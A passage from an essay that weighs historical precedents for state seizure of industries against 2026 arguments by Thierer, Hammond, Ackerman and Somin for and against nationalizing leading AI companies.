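This view has good historical support. The US government directed aircraft makers in the 1940s with contracts, factories and aluminum, and seized very few of them. Britain appointed a new chairman and then a controller at Short Brothers before it took the shares. But governments have sometimes skipped the early stages. Wilson took control of radio on the day the United States entered the First World War. Military dependence alone is also unlikely to lead to seizure, since the US armed forces depended completely on Boeing and never needed to seize it.

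*IV. The Project*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's influential 2024 forecast *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the government will act suddenly and the leading AI companies will merge more or less voluntarily. The railroad precedent makes this somewhat plausible, because the owners welcomed federal control, but they ran their lines as one system only after the government ordered them to.

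### For and against public ownership

In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer opposes every form of state control over AI, including small shareholdings. His best argument is that officials responsible for an industry end up protecting the companies already in it. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the agency that set airline routes and fares and concluded that it had to be abolished.

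Thierer's evidence comes mostly from decades of peacetime regulation, so it has little bearing on a takeover that lasts weeks. The telephone and radio cases would have supported his argument better, because in both, officials helped one company dominate its industry. The aircraft program of the Second World War is harder for him to explain, because the government paid for most of the new factories and the industry grew enormously under private managers.

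Thierer also warns that the Trump administration has used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The warning is fair for shareholdings that carry special rights, but an ordinary minority stake, like the one in Intel, gives the government less power.

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, doubts that the government will buy the leading AI companies. He told Ufberg, in *What AI nationalization could really look like*, that they are too expensive and that the government would probably damage whatever it tried to control. He expects the government to rely on contracts, export controls and security rules instead. Ufberg's article allows for a federal takeover only in an extraordinary crisis but does not say what would count as one, so the four triggers are more useful for judging when nationalization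 might be needed.

Wartime governments usually paid to use a business without buying it, which weakens the objection about price. Hammond's distinction between control and profit is more convincing. He sees a plausible case for a public fund that would share in AI companies' gains. Britain did something comparable in 1915, when it took most of the extra profit from munitions factories and left their owners in place.

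Spencer Ackerman, a journalist on the left, argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the government should take the companies and that their owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". He reasons that the companies describe their technology as vital to national security and as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction, so by their own account it should not belong to a few rich men. This is a serious point about who should decide how to use the technology, but it does not show that the owners should go unpaid, since governments also paid for shells and uranium.

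Ackerman had suggested a legal route the previous November, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. If AI companies needed a bailout, he wrote, the government could use the Defense Production Act to set contract prices at a level just short of confiscation. He correctly reports that Congress let the act's requisition power lapse and that the Supreme Court ruled against Truman in 1952. He hopes Congress will restore the power and the Court will rule differently.

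But the Fifth Amendment would still apply after those changes. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (Somin, 2026) argues that even taking half of the companies' stock, as Senator Sanders has proposed, would violate the amendment's compensation clause. Taking all of it without payment would be even harder to defend.

The bailout is the more realistic part of Ackerman's plan, because a company that needs public money may have to accept a low price. Power Jets' directors accepted a low price because they depended on a government-owned factory, though their shareholders still made a profit. Even when the US government took General Aniline & Film as enemy property in 1942, it eventually negotiated a compromise with the company's Swiss claimants.
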